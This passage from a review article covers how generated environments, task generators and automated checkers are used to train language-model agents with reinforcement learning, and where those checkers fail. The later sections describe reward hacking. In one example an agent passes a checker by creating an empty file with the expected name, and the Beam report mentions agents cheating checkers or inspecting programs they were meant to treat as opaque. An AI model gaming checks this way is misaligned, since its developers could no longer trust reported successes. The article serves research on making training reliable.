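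The outcome depended heavily on what the model received in step 4. Chen and colleagues tried six versions of the prompt and appear to have chosen the best by its results on the test puzzles, which would inflate the final figures. When they added details of the training algorithm and reward to the chosen prompt, the rates fell to 38.8, 24.8 and 14.2%, all lower than with random settings.

The results also depended on which model chose the settings. When the untrained Qwen3-4B chose them, the rates were 45.2, 27.6 and 16.0%. In its first redesign, it gave the whole budget to the four smallest grid sizes, whereas the model in training kept all eight. The model in training gave the 10 by 10 grids only 5% of the puzzles and later 3%, which is sensible if nearly every attempt at them fails.

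People still fixed a good deal:

- **The generator.** The model could change the 24 settings within set limits, but not the rules, the number of pieces or the number of puzzles.
- **The checker and reward.** An answer has to pass eight tests, such as legal moves and no collisions. The reward for a valid answer ranges from 1 for the best possible routes to 0.3 for very long ones, with a penalty for answers of more than 1,500 tokens (word fragments). Early in training this penalty is so heavy that a perfect answer of 4,096 tokens earns zero, the same as a short wrong one.
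- **The guidelines.** These tell the model to master simple tasks before moving to harder ones, so its caution with large grids was partly human advice. Other prompts with the same advice didn't produce that caution, though.

*TRACE* (Kang, Suresh and colleagues) uses an agent's failures to write new environments rather than adjust an existing generator. A language model compares successful and failed attempts and names skills that the failures lack, such as finding the right customer record. It keeps skills that are missing from at least 10% of failures and much more often from failures than from successes. Another model then writes a task generator and checker for each skill. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, the success rate rose by 14.1 points to 47.0%, which was 9.2 points higher than GRPO achieved by training directly on the benchmark with the same number of attempts. Because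 the missing skills came from attempts at the same benchmark, the result shows adaptation to a known environment and is little evidence of how the agent would perform in unfamiliar ones.

### A simulator rewarded for tasks of medium difficulty

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, trained the task writer as well as the agent. Both start as language models with 7 billion parameters. The task writer, which they call the simulator, produces a batch of variations on a task, each with a reference answer or a checker. If the agent solves a share p̂ of the batch, the simulator's reward is:

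exp(−β(p̂ − 0.5)²)

Like learnability, the reward is highest when the agent solves half the batch, and β controls how quickly it falls as the success rate moves away from half. GRPO trains the agent, while the simulator trains on its own tasks, with more weight on those that earned a higher reward. The simulator doesn't train on batches with p̂ below 0.4 or above 0.6. The reward varies little inside that band unless β is large, so this cut-off may affect which tasks the simulator learns from more than the weighting does.

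Guo and colleagues justify the target by analysing a simple learning rule that subtracts the expected reward from the actual one. Under mild assumptions, the average squared size of its updates is within constant factors of the learnability score p(1 − p). GRPO also divides by σ, which gives every group with mixed results the same total weight. With eight attempts per group, 83% of groups have mixed results at a 20% success rate, compared with 99% at 50%. Hitting the target exactly therefore matters less under GRPO than the formula implies.

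They also prove that the simulator's reward ranks tasks correctly if the agent attempts each one often enough. The guarantee is loose. It requires about 220 attempts at each task to ensure a less than 5% chance of ranking one with a 20% success rate above one with a 50% success rate.

The agent's success rate on the simulator's tasks began at 14% and settled mostly between 40 and 60%. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6, and its score on ALFWorld, a text-based household game, rose from 14.2 to 54.5. These gains include the effect of ordinary training data that every version used. GenEnv's validation score was 12.3% higher than with a simulator that wrote new tasks throughout but was never trained, which is a fairer comparison. GenEnv also narrowly beat training on 3.3 times as much data from Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model, by 0.458 to 0.438.

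The 50% success target can reward the simulator for bad tasks when reference answers are wrong. GenEnv counts an attempt as valid training data if it has the right format and the checker runs without an error, but a checker can run without an error even when its reference answer is wrong. Suppose the agent solves every task in a batch, but half of the reference answers are wrong. Its measured success rate is 50%, so the simulator earns the maximum reward even though the tasks are easy and half are mislabelled.

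### Generating whole environments

*AutoEnv* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses language models to create environments with entirely new rules. The system expands a short theme into a description of goals, rules and rewards. Coding agents then write separate layers of code for the rules, for what the player observes, and for turning those observations into text or images. They also write a level generator and a program that estimates the highest possible reward. If the code crashes, they try to repair it.

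Each environment then has to pass three checks. A simple agent plays briefly to expose crashes, and a validator checks that the generator produces levels with reachable goals. Finally, a stronger and a weaker language model play the environment. If the weaker one consistently earns more, the system discards the environment on the assumption that its rewards are close to random.

Of 100 themes, 65 led to environments that passed every check, at an average cost of $4.12 per environment. The pass rate was 60% for themes generated entirely by a language model and 80% for those a person had reviewed. The comparison between models rejected about a quarter of the environments that reached it, far more than the other checks did. But it is a crude test of a reward function, because a stronger model may also be better at exploiting a fault in the function.

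Zhang and colleagues found an unintended difference among the environments that passed. Some have deliberately misleading wording, so that poison restores health and water reduces it. Language models scored higher in these than in the normally worded ones, but when the researchers reversed only the wording of normal environments, scores fell by 68.8%. The generator had probably made the misleading environments simpler in other ways. Someone who trained an agent on them could therefore mistake its higher scores for evidence that it can cope with misleading descriptions.

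AutoEnv used its environments mainly to test agents and to tune their prompts and code. The best single tuning method raised the average score by only 3 points across 36 environments, compared with about 8 points on a subset of six. The paper shows that varied environments are cheap to produce, but it does not show that reinforcement learning on them makes agents robust.

### Transfer from coding problems

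The strongest evidence of transfer comes from *Generalizable End-to-End Tool-Use RL with Synthetic CodeGym* (Du, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which turned programming exercises with known solutions into tasks for tool-using agents. One exercise is to find the number closest to a target in a sorted list. In the CodeGym version, the agent can't see the list. It has one tool that gives the list's length and the target, another that gives the number at a single position, and a third that submits the answer.

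CodeGym uses a language model to extract tools from an exercise's original solution, and the model may leave out a tool that the task needs. To check for this, CodeGym generates ten programs that try to solve the task using only the extracted tools, and it accepts the environment if at least one program passes every test. This proves that an answer is reachable, but a mistake in the original solution would still end up in the checker.

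Further filters remove tasks that need fewer than 10 tool calls or more than 256, and tasks that a 32-billion-parameter model solves more than once in four attempts. This leaves about 13,000 environments. The filters keep tasks that the model never solved, which is safer here than elsewhere because a program has already solved each one.

Du and colleagues trained several models on CodeGym with GRPO and tested them on tasks unrelated to programming exercises. The table gives scores before and after training:

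| Model | Airline service | Shop service | Household game | Logic puzzles | Average of six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.8 → 17.3 | 4.5 → 7.6 | 43.6 → 51.3 | 11.3 → 12.6 | 24.2 → 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 26.8 → 31.2 | 41.4 → 54.4 | 66.8 → 80.8 | 24.2 → 29.0 | 42.3 → 49.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.2 → 31.2 | 49.2 → 57.0 | 80.4 → 82.8 | 27.6 → 31.5 | 46.2 → 50.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 37.6 → 43.2 | 37.7 → 43.0 | 62.4 → 64.4 | 79.9 → 76.6 | 54.2 → 56.6 |

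These held-out tasks differ in subject from the training tasks, since nothing in CodeGym involves airlines or kitchens. Most gains were moderate, and a few scores fell slightly. QwQ-32B, a model that writes out long chains of reasoning, got worse at logic puzzles. The household scores come from only 50 problems, and the larger models had a single training run each.

Without the difficulty filters, the 32-billion-parameter model averaged 46.2 instead of 49.6. Training the original model to imitate the correct sequences of tool calls lowered its average to 41.3. Training it to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts raised its average to 47.9, so most of the benefit was available without reinforcement learning.

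### Choosing the mix

In *Beyond Simply Environment Scaling* (August 2026), Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that training on hundreds of environments can be a waste, even if each one costs only a few dollars. They collected 200 environments in which an agent works from images, and compared training on all of them with training on 30, using the same total computation.

Their selection method first analyses 40 attempts at each environment to work out which abilities it requires. It then builds the set one environment at a time. An environment scores points for abilities the set doesn't yet cover, and loses points for resembling or conflicting with one already chosen. Two environments conflict when their training gradients point in opposing directions, so learning one tends to undo the other.

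Averaged over two model sizes, and over both the training environments and held-out ones, the selected 30 improved scores by 95.6% relative to the untrained models. Training on all 200 improved them by 43.4%. This comparison favours the smaller set, because Zhu and colleagues tested each model partly on the environments it had trained on, and each of the 30 got more training. The held-out results for the smaller model are more informative:

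| Training environments | Single-step tasks | Multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 9.5 |
| All 200 | 17.6 | 8.3 |
| 30, spread evenly over human categories | 17.9 | 7.1 |
| 30, selected | 21.0 | 12.2 |
| 30, selected, with a curriculum | 22.1 | 16.8 |

Training on 30 environments drawn from human-defined categories did no better than training on all 200, so a smaller set was not enough by itself. Removing the part of the score for avoiding conflicts cut the relative gain on held-out environments from 40.3% to 2.8%. The curriculum gives the agent written descriptions of the images at first, then gradually removes them while making each task larger. Even the best held-out scores remained low.

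The advice may matter less for agents that work only with text. Zhu and colleagues compared one model trained on a mixture of environments with separate models trained on each environment. The single model's average scores were 10.7% lower when the environments used images, but only 1.3% lower when the same environments used text.

### What a faulty checker teaches

The grid puzzles have exact rules, so a short program can recognise every valid answer. For most useful tasks, success is harder to define in code, and a generated checker can reward a failed attempt (a false positive) or reject a successful one (a false negative).

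*Checking the Checkers* (2026) works out the effect on GRPO when the errors are random. If the false-positive rate is ρ⁺ and the false-negative rate is ρ⁻, a correct attempt earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺. GRPO learns from the difference:

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 0.6, so right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones, but the difference is smaller than with a perfect checker. If the two rates add up to more than 1, J is negative and wrong answers receive more reward on average. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) added artificial errors to the checkers of programming tasks and found that learning reversed at about J = 0, including on tasks outside the training set.

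Few checkers are that bad on average, but a checker's average error rate doesn't show how its mistakes affect training on the hardest tasks. Suppose a task is unsolvable and its checker accepts 10% of wrong answers. With a perfect checker, all eight attempts would fail and the model would learn nothing. With this one, there is a 57% chance that at least one attempt earns a reward. If exactly one does, GRPO gives it a value of 2.65, more than either success got in the earlier example, and the model learns to repeat whatever got the wrong answer accepted.

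Real errors are rarely random either. If a checker looks only for a file with the right name, an agent that creates an empty file with that name will always pass. If few attempts do this at first, the measured false-positive rate will be low, but it will rise as training makes the trick more common. This is reward hacking, and an estimate of J from the start of training does not predict it.

### How often generated tasks are broken

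*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (2026) found that only 48.6% of tasks were initially possible in websites that language models had generated for training. Simple rules caught structural errors but missed broken steps in the middle of a task, and a single review by a language model also left many of these faults. Three rounds of testing and repair raised the share of feasible tasks to 90.7%, and further rounds added little.

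Agents trained on the unrepaired websites did poorly on new ones, because flaws in the training websites caused many of their failures during training. Extra rewards for partial progress helped only a little, since the measures of progress could also be wrong. Combining repaired websites with progress rewards gave the best results.

Generated checkers are less reliable still. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 language models write checkers for 222 agent tasks, then tested the checkers on 4,993 hidden cases, including unusual valid solutions and deliberate attacks. On a score that gives equal weight to accepting valid solutions and rejecting invalid ones, the models ranged from 10.6 to 62.1 out of 100. The checkers were better at rejecting bad solutions than at accepting good ones. Most of the wrong rejections the researchers analysed came from checkers that accepted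 no solution at all, which makes a task as useless for training as an impossible one.

Human-written checkers also have faults, so generated checkers shouldn't be judged against perfection. *Veritas* (2026) audited the official checkers of published benchmarks and confirmed each fault by running an example. In Agents' Last Exam, 27 of 82 checkers accepted a wrong solution or rejected a correct one. In DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks with hand-written checks, 36 of 106 checkers gave full marks to the reference solution with a piece missing. These are minimum figures, because the audit may have missed other faults.

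### Catching the faults

Li and colleagues' survey says there are well-established methods for checking that environments are correct, but not for judging their variety or realism. The error rates above make that hard to accept for checkers. One common safeguard is to solve each task before using it. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (2026), every generated task comes with a program that carries out the task on the site and records the result that the checker will expect. For example, it sorts a list of apartments by price and records the first name. This catches impossible tasks, but if the program sorts by the wrong column, the checker will expect the wrong apartment.

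Yin and colleagues observed the same problem when models tested their own checkers. The test solutions passed because they shared the checker's mistaken assumptions. Some models submitted a checker without confirming that any correct solution passed it. Tests are more useful when their source doesn't share the checker's code or its author's interpretation of the task.

A second check can also help during training. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) keeps a fast rule-based checker for mathematics and has a small language model review the answers it rejects. Such checkers often reject correct answers because of their format. The review addresses only these false negatives, and language models used as judges tend to make the opposite error, accepting wrong answers.

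The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how one developer combined several filters for tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The developer discarded tasks that a strong model couldn't solve in a set number of attempts and tasks where an agent cheated the checker. People and automated reviewers also examined the tasks and attempts at them. They found that some generated tasks let the agent open and analyse a program it was supposed to use without looking inside.

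Discarding tasks that a strong model can't solve removes impossible tasks and tasks whose checkers reject every answer, but it also removes the hardest valid tasks. A developer who wants to train a model beyond the strongest one available needs another way to show that a task is possible, such as CodeGym's known solutions. Filtering out tasks that one agent has cheated on leaves any loopholes that agent didn't find, and the model in training may find them later.
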